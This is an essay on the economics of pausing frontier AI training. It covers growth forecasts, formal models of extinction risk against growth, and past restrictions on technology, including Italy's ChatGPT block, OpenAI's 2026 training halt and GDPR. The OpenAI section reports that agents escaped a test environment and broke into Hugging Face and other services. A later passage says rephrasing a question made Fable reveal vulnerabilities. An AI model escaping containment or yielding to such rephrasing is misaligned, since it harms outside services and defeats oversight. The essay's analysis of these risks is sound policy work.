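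The growth AI adds and the share of it that depends on newer models tend to rise together. Today's models could not make the economy grow by 12 percent a year however widely firms used them, so nearly all of the gain in the bottom row depends on newer ones. If AI adds a percentage point or less, slow adoption is probably the reason, and most of the gain can come from existing models. The realistic cost of a one-year delay therefore ranges from well under $1 trillion to around $50 trillion, and it is large relative to a $33 trillion economy only under forecasts near the top of the range.

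A small chance of very fast growth greatly raises the expected cost of a delay. Suppose all gains need newer models, and there is a 90 percent chance that AI adds 1 percentage point to annual growth and a 10 percent chance that it adds 10. The expected cost of the delay is then about $9 trillion, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the less likely case. Opponents of a pause can use this argument without claiming that explosive growth is likely. But they then have to accept the same reasoning about unlikely disasters, where a small probability of an enormous loss also accounts for most of the expected loss.

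The gap closes only if the period of fast growth ends. If AI permanently raised growth to 12 percent, the delayed economy would always be a year behind and about 9 percent smaller. The person who posted *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* online answered Collison's question about lost welfare with an argument from Paul Christiano that growth must eventually stop. Even at 1 percent of today's rate, growth would require every atom in the galaxy to be worth vastly more than all of modern society within a small fraction of the sun's remaining life. A delay therefore hurts people who live through it but leaves their distant descendants no worse off. The poster granted that most people care far more about the next 30 years than about the distant future, and for them the delay is still a real loss.

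### Ten percent growth or nine

In the Collison interview, Amodei proposed accepting 9 percent growth instead of 10 as an insurance premium, rather than pausing. Over ten years, a $33 trillion economy growing at 9 percent instead of 10 would produce about $32 trillion less, or 5.5 percent of its total output. Delaying 10 percent growth by one year, with 2 percent growth in the meantime, would cost about $42 trillion over the same period, so Amodei's premium costs about as much as a nine-month pause.

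The long-term effect of slower growth depends on whether the gains are lost or only spread over more years. If AI has a fixed amount to contribute, an economy gaining 7 extra points a year needs about eleven and a half years to reach the total that one gaining 8 reaches in ten. It gets there about 17 months late, compared with 12 months late after a one-year pause.

Anyone who accepts the premium can't reject a short pause just because of the lost growth. The reasons Amodei gave in that interview, rival states and hostile investors, concern whether a pause is possible. His plan of September 2026 may also cost more than the premium he quoted a year earlier. He wrote then that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If pacing the frontier gained a full year by delaying all of AI's growth by a year, it would cost the same $42 trillion, however the labs spread out the delay. It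 would take a separate calculation to find how much danger the year would have to remove to be worth that cost.

### Benefits and harms outside GDP

In Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans at the end of 2025, 48 percent put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI (Anthropic, 2026). Only 23 percent named technological progress.

GDP leaves out the years of life that a cure adds, which could be worth a great deal. About 600,000 Americans die of cancer each year. If better models would eventually lead to treatments that prevented half of these deaths, and a pause delayed those treatments by a year, about 300,000 more people would die. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the loss would be at least $3 trillion. That is nearly as much as the output a one-year pause would forgo over a decade if AI adds 1 percentage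 point to annual growth.

The estimate assumes that the quality of AI models limits medical progress. But a new drug also needs years of human trials, which may delay a cure more than a shortage of ideas does. Weak links limit scientific research too. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, AI's contribution to research raises labor productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because research still needs physical work. A pause that left current models available for research would also let scientists work through ideas they already have.

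Many of AI's everyday benefits are not counted in GDP either. Hindustan Times' *AI’s Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* describes how researchers estimated their value for 2024. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, then multiplied the average answer, $98, by 82 million users and twelve months. The result was about fourteen times the $7 billion that four large AI companies earned from these tools in the United States. Such survey answers are rough, and people would keep today's tools during a pause. But if consumers also captured most of the value of the next models, the sums in the table would be too low.

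Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that future GDP growth and future prosperity are less connected than many people realize. GDP tracks prosperity well when everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions however rich they become, but neither condition is likely to hold in an economy transformed by AI.

GDP also leaves out harms. Anthropic's survey found that 64 percent of Americans feared losing jobs to AI and 56 percent feared that people would become mentally dependent on it. The national accounts reflect lost wages but not the distress of long unemployment. In the extreme scenario, 17.9 percent of cognitive workers, meaning those in management, professional, sales and office jobs, are unemployed in 2030. The scenarios also leave out the catastrophic risks that a pause is meant to reduce.

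Even the gains that GDP does count may go to few people. In the extreme scenario, total income from work in 2030 is only 0.5 percent higher than it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. Office workers' wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been, and wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher. Nearly all of the loss from a year's delay would therefore fall on owners of capital. But the delay would also cost builders and nurses' aides some income, and it would postpone the tax revenue that, according to Jack Clark of Anthropic, could pay to help people who lose their jobs.

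A slowdown and a pause differ more in their effects on workers than in their effects on GDP. In the model, unemployment rises because AI displaces office workers faster than other employers can hire them. A one-year pause followed by growth at full speed would only delay the layoffs by a year, unless governments used the year to prepare. A slowdown would spread the layoffs over more years and give people more time to find other work.

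## Economic theory on trading growth against catastrophe

Delaying all of AI's growth by a year would cost about $42 trillion over a decade if Amodei's growth forecast is right, and about $3.8 trillion if AI adds one percentage point a year. To compare these costs with a risk of extinction, economists start from what people will pay to avoid small risks to their own lives. At $10 million each, close to the figure regulators use, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $3,400 trillion. A year's delay would therefore be worth $42 trillion if it cut the chance of extinction by about 1.2 percentage points, and $3.8 trillion if it cut the chance by about a tenth of a point.

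These thresholds are low, so the case for a delay depends mostly on whether the extra time would make AI safer. The estimate leaves out future generations and the lives that faster medical progress would save, and it holds the value of life constant even as people get richer. Economists have built models that fill some of these gaps, with conclusions ranging from stopping AI development at once to accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction.

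### When to stop

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined a society that can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption per person by a fraction *g* and brings a probability *δ* that everyone dies. When society switches the AI off, the danger ends and the survivors keep their higher consumption for good. Write *c* for a person's yearly consumption and *u*(*c*) for the wellbeing, or utility, that it gives them, with death counted as zero. One more year of use has a cost and a benefit:

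1. The cost is a probability *δ* of losing *u*(*c*), so the expected loss per person is *δ* × *u*(*c*).
2. The benefit is extra consumption of *g* × *c*. Each extra dollar adds *u*′(*c*) of utility, so the gain is *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*).
3. Both amounts apply to the same people in every later year, so the size of the population and the length of the future cancel out.

Society should continue while the benefit is larger and stop when the two are equal, which happens when

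*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / *δ*.

The left side is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. A life valued at $10 million with 40 years remaining comes to $250,000 a year, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year.

Suppose AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, so that *g*/*δ* is 10. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and the left side of the equation is a constant plus the natural logarithm of *c*. To raise the left side from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10 percent a year. The chance of surviving 40 years of 1 percent risk is *e*^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to make living standards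 55 times as high.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, *g*/*δ* is only 5, which is already below 6, so society should never start. The highest yearly risk worth taking at today's living standards is one-sixth of the growth rate, or about 1.7 percent if AI brings 10 percent growth and 0.17 percent if it brings 1 percent. People who expect small gains from AI therefore have reason to tolerate much less risk than people who expect very large ones.

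The answer changes sharply if extra consumption matters less to the rich than logarithmic utility implies. Economists use a number, *γ*, to describe how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if *γ* is 1, a quarter if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3. Jones's results for a 1 percent yearly risk are as follows.

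| *γ* | Consumption when society stops | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

Much of economics uses values of *γ* above 1, and Jones also tends to favor them. Logarithmic utility (*γ* = 1) implies that a society would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing.

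The rule also leads to different decisions for rich and poor people. With logarithmic utility, a person who consumes a tenth as much as the average American has a ratio of about 3.7 instead of 6. An AI with a 2 percent yearly risk would be worth using for that person but too dangerous for the average American.

Longer lives would justify taking more risk. In a second model, adopting AI carries an immediate, one-time risk of extinction, and if society survives, growth is 10 percent instead of 2 percent. When *γ* is 2, adoption is worthwhile if that risk is below 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit rises to 29 percent. Infinite consumption without longer lives would raise it only to 7.1 percent. Additional consumption is worth less as people get richer, but extra years of life directly offset the years that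 extinction would take. Cures are therefore a far better argument against a pause than GDP growth. But the 29 percent limit applies to a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. After a one-year pause, the longer lives would still be available, a year later.

The yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent are, in Jones's words, "completely made up." He also leaves out safety research and notes that it may be best to wait until it has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include safety progress during a pause and, after correcting a coding error, reported in August 2025 that some pause was optimal in certain cases. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid even small extinction risks. That is several times the yearly cost of a one-year delay if AI adds one percentage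 point to growth. The planner would give up more if AI made the economy grow faster, because there would be more to lose.

### Learning about the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a society that, unlike Jones's, has to find out how dangerous its AI is. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that AI will cause a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance, which falls to about 8 percent after 20 such years. If disaster strikes, half of the industries using AI can't go back to their old methods, and each of those suffers yearly damage worth one to five times its output.

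The best plan is to let the least dangerous industries adopt AI first and the others follow as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable AI does more damage when it goes wrong, and because in a fast-growing economy most of the benefits lie far in the future, where a short delay hardly affects them. But if the damage would be smaller than what the industry produces with AI, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

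The 40 years are a weak argument for pausing training. In this model, AI improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so an industry that waits gets a better AI later. Halting training would also stop that improvement, so it would cost more. The model better supports limiting AI use in dangerous industries.

Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion depends on the assumption that time alone reveals the danger. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, assumed instead that society learns only by using AI. His 2024 paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses a model with two periods. To illustrate his reasoning, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, does damage of 3. Without any learning, society should use AI only if the chance of harm is below one in three. If using it across the whole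 economy in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and society can then switch it off, the trial is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below one in two. If nobody can switch it off, society should be more careful. At a chance of one in three, the best course is to start by using AI in half the economy.

Gans's assumptions fit harms such as job losses and disinformation, which appear only when many people use AI and which governments can partly undo. They are a poor fit for a loss of human control, which nobody could reverse. A pause on training would also leave existing models in use, so society would keep learning from them but would learn nothing about models that nobody had built.

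### When speed lowers risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster economic growth can make society safer. They distinguish state risk from transition risk. State risk is a yearly chance of disaster that lasts as long as society stays at a given level of technology, such as the risk of nuclear war. Transition risk comes with the step to a new technology and disappears once society has taken it (Goff, 2025).

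Faster progress reduces state risk in two ways. First, it shortens the time society spends in danger. Suppose existing weapons carry a 0.1 percent yearly chance of ending civilization, and progress would remove the danger after 100 years. The total risk is about 10 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the danger lasts 50 years and the total risk is about 5 percent. Second, growth leads society to spend heavily on protection sooner, because richer people spend more on safety. As in Jones's rule, this happens because the value of life rises faster than consumption.

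By the same figures, a one-year pause would add about a tenth of a percentage point to the risk from other dangers. The pause would make humanity safer overall if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that.

Speed doesn't reduce transition risk, because society has to take the same steps either way, and it increases the risk if hurrying makes each step more dangerous. Suppose taking one step a year carries a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe and taking two carries 3 percent. The total risk over ten steps is then about 10 percent at the slow pace and 14 percent at the fast one. The conclusion for AI depends on whether hurrying makes each step more dangerous, and a lab that rushes a model out has less time to test it.

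In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, cites their work to argue that the habit of slowing down in uncertain times is "structurally misguided." But the passage it quotes includes the exception for hurried steps. The result is also about technological growth in general, so someone can accept it and still want faster progress in vaccines and slower progress in AI.

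### How long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would cure aging and extend this to about 1,400 years. Launching it at once then raises their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, *x* must be below about 33 percent.

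Bostrom also asks how long people should wait if safety research reduces the danger every year. People should launch when the remaining risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterward (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table gives the best waiting times.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
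|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In the model, if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people should launch once it is down to about 19 percent. That threshold is too high because the model overstates how many people die during a short wait. It assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. At that rate, the launch threshold drops to about 6 percent, and someone facing a 20 percent starting risk should wait close to a decade instead of eight months.

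Leaving out future generations matters more. Extinction would prevent the lives of everyone not yet born, while a delay would harm them very little. Bostrom told a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls the paper's position accelerationist and "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, and he objects even though older people in Bostrom's model have more reason than younger ones to want a quick launch.

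Even so, Bostrom favors a pause in many of his scenarios. In these, the best plan is to move quickly to a system capable of superintelligence, then wait a few months or years before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to advance fastest once such a system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. Amodei rejected the pause proposed in 2023 for a similar reason, but he thinks current models are already worth slowing down to examine.

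In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the Texas A&M economist Li Gan (2026) asked whether a regulator could promise to limit both the danger from AI and the delay in developing it. The paper's numbers are judgments rather than measurements, and come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI. The group estimates that labs working at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control of it.

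The proposed cap on risk is close to 1 percent a month. Without protection, the final model would exceed the cap 57-fold, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. If a lab put all its computing into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The leading country can delay for about a year before a rival catches up, which gives the lab 30 months to do this work. The lab therefore cannot meet the cap and stay ahead of the rival if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed.

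In Li Gan's plan, the lab first devotes all its computing to safety and then repeats the development it would have done anyway. Because a lab's computing quadruples every year in the scenario, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its machines to keep to the old schedule, instead of half, and can use the rest for safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to meet both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the version with the smallest loss takes 7.5 months, and customers lose 4.1 percent of that value.

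The whole result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If that research is not very productive, the same cap could require years of delay. Li Gan's estimates still show that a well-designed pause could cost customers far less than growth forecasts predict for frontier-wide delays, because the machines keep accumulating while the lab waits.

### What a company leaves out

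The planners in these models count everyone's losses, but firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model bear only part of the damage from a disaster, so they adopt AI too early. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be profitable for social media platforms but disastrous for democracy, so the platforms might adopt AI first when they should adopt it last.

A tax set separately for each industry could correct this. With the paper's example numbers, if a disaster would do damage worth four times an industry's output and firms would bear half of it, the right initial tax would be about 70 percent of output, enough to keep AI out for years. A uniform tax delays adoption in every industry but can't change which industries adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider letting low-risk industries adopt AI freely while banning it in dangerous ones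 until a set date.

Extinction widens the gap between private and social costs, since a company can lose no more than it owns. If a lab worth $2 trillion took a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, its shareholders' expected financial loss would be $20 billion. The expected loss to Americans, at $10 million a life, would be $34 trillion. The lab's managers would die too, so they have a strong personal reason to be careful. But *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) found that selfish people who value their own survival should still accept riskier gambles than humanity should. Someone who counts only their own life leaves out future generations, as Bostrom's calculation does.

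Competition adds a second distortion, because part of what a lab gains from a release is business taken from rivals. Suppose two equal labs can each release a new model now or wait six months to test it. A lab that releases alone gains $30 billion, including $25 billion in business taken from the other. If both release, neither takes customers from the other, and each gains $5 billion in new business. Releasing now costs a lab $15 billion in expected accidents.

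| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lab waits | $0 | −$25 billion |
| Lab releases | +$15 billion | −$10 billion |

Each lab earns more by releasing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and lose $10 billion each. A rule that made both wait would prevent these losses. This is the reasoning behind Amodei's request for common limits.

The standard reply is that private gains also leave out the benefits to users. Gans notes that economists usually worry that innovation is too slow, because inventors collect only part of the benefit. This gap is large for AI, since users value today's tools at many times what the companies earn from them.

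Suppose a new model would earn the $2 trillion lab $20 billion and be worth another $280 billion to users. If it carries no risk of catastrophe, it is worth far more to society than to the lab, and a pause would do real harm. But the total benefit of $300 billion justifies a chance of extinction no higher than about 1 in 11,000. The lab's shareholders would accept a chance of up to 1 in 100, because they stand to gain $20 billion and lose $2 trillion. If the risk is between those two figures, the lab would release a model that society should refuse. The benefits to users are a good argument against a pause when the worst outcome is an ordinary harm, but a weak one if a model carries even a small risk of extinction.

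In a separate paper, Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterward often works better than restricting them beforehand. Making them pay works for damage they can afford to cover.

### Dangers of the delay itself

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Work may move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries. A law that exempts national security may push research into the military, where there is less public oversight. A government might also build surveillance powers to enforce the pause and then keep them.

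Other dangers on the list arise outside the lab. A pause could cause a recession and make people more hostile to one another, although halting training alone would probably not cause a recession unless lenders panicked. A pause would also expose people for longer to the misuse of existing models, which better AI might have helped to prevent. In Li Gan's terms, a pause removes the danger of building a stronger model but not the danger of running the current one.

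The most technical objection to a pause is the overhang. If companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms while large training runs stop, the first run after the pause could be a huge leap. In Li Gan's scenario, computing grows fourfold in a year and better algorithms may make each chip about three times as effective, so the first run after a one-year pause could use roughly twelve times the effective computing of the last one before it. Li Gan's plan uses the same growth for safety, since a lab with more machines can return to its old schedule with capacity to spare. But unless the law also limits the pace of development after the pause, the next step could be more dangerous than the one postponed.

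These dangers depend on who imposes the pause. A leading lab that pauses on its own faces few of them, and its pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom says leads are now only a few months, so such a pause would be short. A government moratorium can last longer but brings most of the listed dangers. A tightly enforced international ban would keep research from moving elsewhere, but it could become permanent because development could not continue anywhere else.

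A temporary pause can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. When the restart date arrives, the danger of restarting is near and the benefits are distant, so officials may postpone the restart, and their successors may do the same. The Sanders and Casar bill runs this risk because its pause has no fixed end date, and a Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department that has to write the rules. A pause that expired on a set date unless Congress renewed it would reduce this risk, but training might then resume before the safety work was finished.

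## What happened when technology was restricted before

Nobody has stopped frontier AI training across the whole industry, so no past case directly tests what a pause would cost. Governments, scientists and individual companies have stopped narrower kinds of work, and researchers have measured the economic effects of some of these restrictions.

| Case | What stopped | For how long | What went on |
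|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2023 | Access to ChatGPT | About four weeks | Training everywhere, rival chatbots |
| OpenAI, 2026 | One stage of training for its newest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Sales, smaller runs, all other labs |
| European data protection law | Use of personal data without a legal basis | Since 2018 | Products that comply |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Certain gene-splicing experiments | About seven months | The rest of biology |
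| Genetically modified crops in the EU | Approval of new crops | Almost six years | Laboratory research, farming elsewhere |

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it had concluded that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

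Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied how Italy's block on ChatGPT affected programmers, using public activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They had a first answer within three weeks. They followed more than 8,000 programmers and compared the change in Italy with the change over the same days in Austria and France. In the first two working days of the block, Italians who listed an employer became about 50 percent less likely to publish a finished version of their software, but they then recovered. Only 2.4 percent of these programmers published a version on a typical day, however, and broader measures of their coding did not change significantly. Italians also used more tools that disguise a user's location, and the economists thought time spent getting around the block explained the drop.

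Kreitmeir and Raschky withdrew the paper that reported the 50 percent figure and replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). In the new paper, they added Spain, raised the sample to over 36,000 programmers, and compared four working days before the block with four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, though Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to be active in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. They suggest that the ChatGPT of early 2023 often produced faulty code, which novices struggled to detect and correct.

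A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion. It tracked 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut the Italians' coding activity by 6.4 percent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6 percent more. Novices lost the most output, contrary to Kreitmeir and Raschky's finding. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to show the effect, because software passes through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing.

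Their estimate of how much output programmers lost during the whole block is better because it covers a longer window. The loss is still small, since 6.4 percent for four weeks is about half a percent of a programmer's yearly output. Both teams also counted activity on public projects, which can rise or fall without much change in finished work, as Chen and Stratton found in company records.

The stock market result looks much larger. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian companies more exposed to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by around 9 percent during the ban. If a company's shares are worth 15 years of its profits, 9 percent is about 16 months of profit. Four weeks without one chatbot, while rival products stayed available, can't have cost that much. Investors may have expected the block to last or to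 spread to other products, or something else may have held back the exposed companies that month. If investors feared a longer block, a pause with no end date, like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, would hurt share prices more than the same pause with an end date.

In a later version of the research, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu and colleagues reported a narrower finding with a more convincing design. They compared Italian and foreign financial analysts who covered the same company. During the ban, the Italians used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts. Because both groups covered the same company, changes at the company can't explain the difference.

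According to Savat (2023) in *A cautionary tale*, Bertomeu said that the authority had acted without consulting the people affected or any elected official, and that regulation should rest on careful cost-benefit analysis. The criticism of the procedure is fair. But a cost-benefit analysis would also have to count what Italians gained when OpenAI addressed the privacy concerns, and none of these studies includes that gain.

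Italy blocked an existing model in 2023 but did not restrict training, the reverse of what a training pause would do. The case is better evidence about the provision in the Sanders and Casar bill that could force companies to disable models people already use. The economic harm from that provision would probably be greater than in Italy, because Italians could switch to other chatbots or disguise their location, and because far more people now depend on AI at work.

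### OpenAI's two weeks

The closest thing to a pause on frontier training happened at a single company, OpenAI. In July 2026 its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped its newest models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It also halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models for two weeks.

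OpenAI restored some of the work under tighter controls. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, and that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The largest planned run restarted on August 28 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The Israeli news site Ynet described the halt as covering a large part of OpenAI's development work. By OpenAI's own account, the halt covered reinforcement learning and experiments with tools, but not pretraining.

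OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of idle machines and delayed models.

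Anthropic's accounts provide a rough upper limit on the cost of the idle machines. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026, or about $230 million a week. If OpenAI spent a similar amount and all its research machines stood idle for two weeks, it would have wasted about $460 million, or roughly 1 percent of annual revenue at July's rate of more than $40 billion a year. The true figure must be lower, since much of the research continued.

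The new safeguards may cost more than the halt. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds about 20 percent to the computing they use. If half of a $12 billion yearly research budget were spent on monitored models, the extra cost would be $1.2 billion a year, more than twice the cost of two idle weeks.

OpenAI's customers had little time to notice when the company slowed the release of Astra, its next model, because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI announced the slowdown on August 7 and released Astra on September 3. By mid-September, Astra made up about 13 percent of the business AI spending that Ramp tracks, compared with about 8 percent for Anthropic's Fable, according to The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*. Developers on OpenRouter spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and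 a half years.

So a lab can stop part of its training for two weeks, delay a release and still gain customers. But Astra already existed when the halt began, and the runs OpenAI held back longest were for later versions. Any setback would appear in those models, and a delay of a few weeks is hard to detect in a release schedule that changes for many reasons. OpenAI also chose when to restart, so its lenders and suppliers never had to wonder whether research would resume.

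OpenAI is not publicly traded, so it has no share price that could show how investors reacted. Shares in SoftBank, one of its main investors, fell 13.2 percent in Tokyo a month later, after Amodei's first essay and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not list in 2026. Shares in the memory chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell 3.7 and 5.3 percent. A slowdown in training would threaten all three companies, so SoftBank's much larger drop was probably due in good part to the postponed listing.

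### What restraint costs a single lab

Anthropic held back a model before OpenAI did. In June 2026 it released a safer version of Mythos, its model most capable of cyberattacks, and a product manager said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Amodei counts delaying Mythos among Anthropic's costly choices, along with strictly filtering biology questions and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi accepts that such choices had substantial costs, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

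That June the American government imposed a restriction of its own, an export control on Anthropic's newest models. Amazon researchers had reportedly found that rephrasing a question was enough to make Fable reveal software vulnerabilities, and had taken the finding to the White House, according to Fortune (2026). Unlike the controls on chips, this one applied to the finished models. It came days after Anthropic published a paper recommending that the world preserve "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

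The order's cost is hard to see in Anthropic's revenue. The Standard reports that sales were running at over $65 billion a year by the end of July, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Astra's arrival and complaints about Anthropic's models can also explain that.

On October 26 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document American companies must file before selling shares to the public. It warns investors that moving too slowly or too fast could harm the company. Anthropic concedes that its safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that slower growth could also leave the company short of cash to pay for its fixed computing contracts.

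On the other side, Anthropic warns that it may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release, which could force it to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" (The New Republic, *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*). If AI begins to build its successors, new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's IPO prospectus also includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

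These warnings don't include probabilities or estimated costs. Companies about to sell shares routinely list everything that could go wrong, so a warning is weak evidence that managers expect the event. A more informative figure, reported in Yeni Şafak, is that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If a lab released nothing for six months while its rivals carried on, it would be selling only models of an age at which most customer spending has moved to newer ones. Like Anthropic's slower third quarter, this figure is evidence about the risk of one lab stopping alone, not about a pause that binds every lab.

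Anthropic's original 2023 policy on catastrophic risks included a commitment to pause development, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A new version in 2026 dropped the promise to slow or stop on its own, and Anthropic presented that version as a way to improve transparency and accountability. thezvi similarly interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but wants the rest of Amodei's pacing plan to apply to the whole industry.

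Amodei argues that a careful company pulls its competitors toward better practices, most strongly when it leads the field. A company that falls behind through caution, for example by stopping alone, loses some of this influence as well as sales. Amodei says that Anthropic would still stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

New shareholders could not easily prevent that. According to thezvi, the founders will together hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. Altman told interviewers that OpenAI can also make decisions that don't necessarily serve its business or its shareholders, because it is a private company.

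### Data protection law and new companies

Economists know more about the cost of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide sales. Opponents of AI regulation often cite it as proof that rules drive away investment. European executives raised the same worry when they asked for a delay to the AI Act.

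Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. Weekly deals in the EU fell by about 18 percent relative to the American trend, and the average amount raised per deal fell by about 40 percent.

The study measured European deals relative to American ones. If American deals had grown by 10 percent while European ones stayed flat, this method would have recorded a European fall of about 9 percent. American venture funding was booming in 2018. The study also covered only the first few months of the law, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it. European venture investment reached about $100 billion in 2021, several times its 2018 level, although a worldwide boom lifted that figure too. The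 study is good evidence of an early shock, but it can't show a lasting loss.

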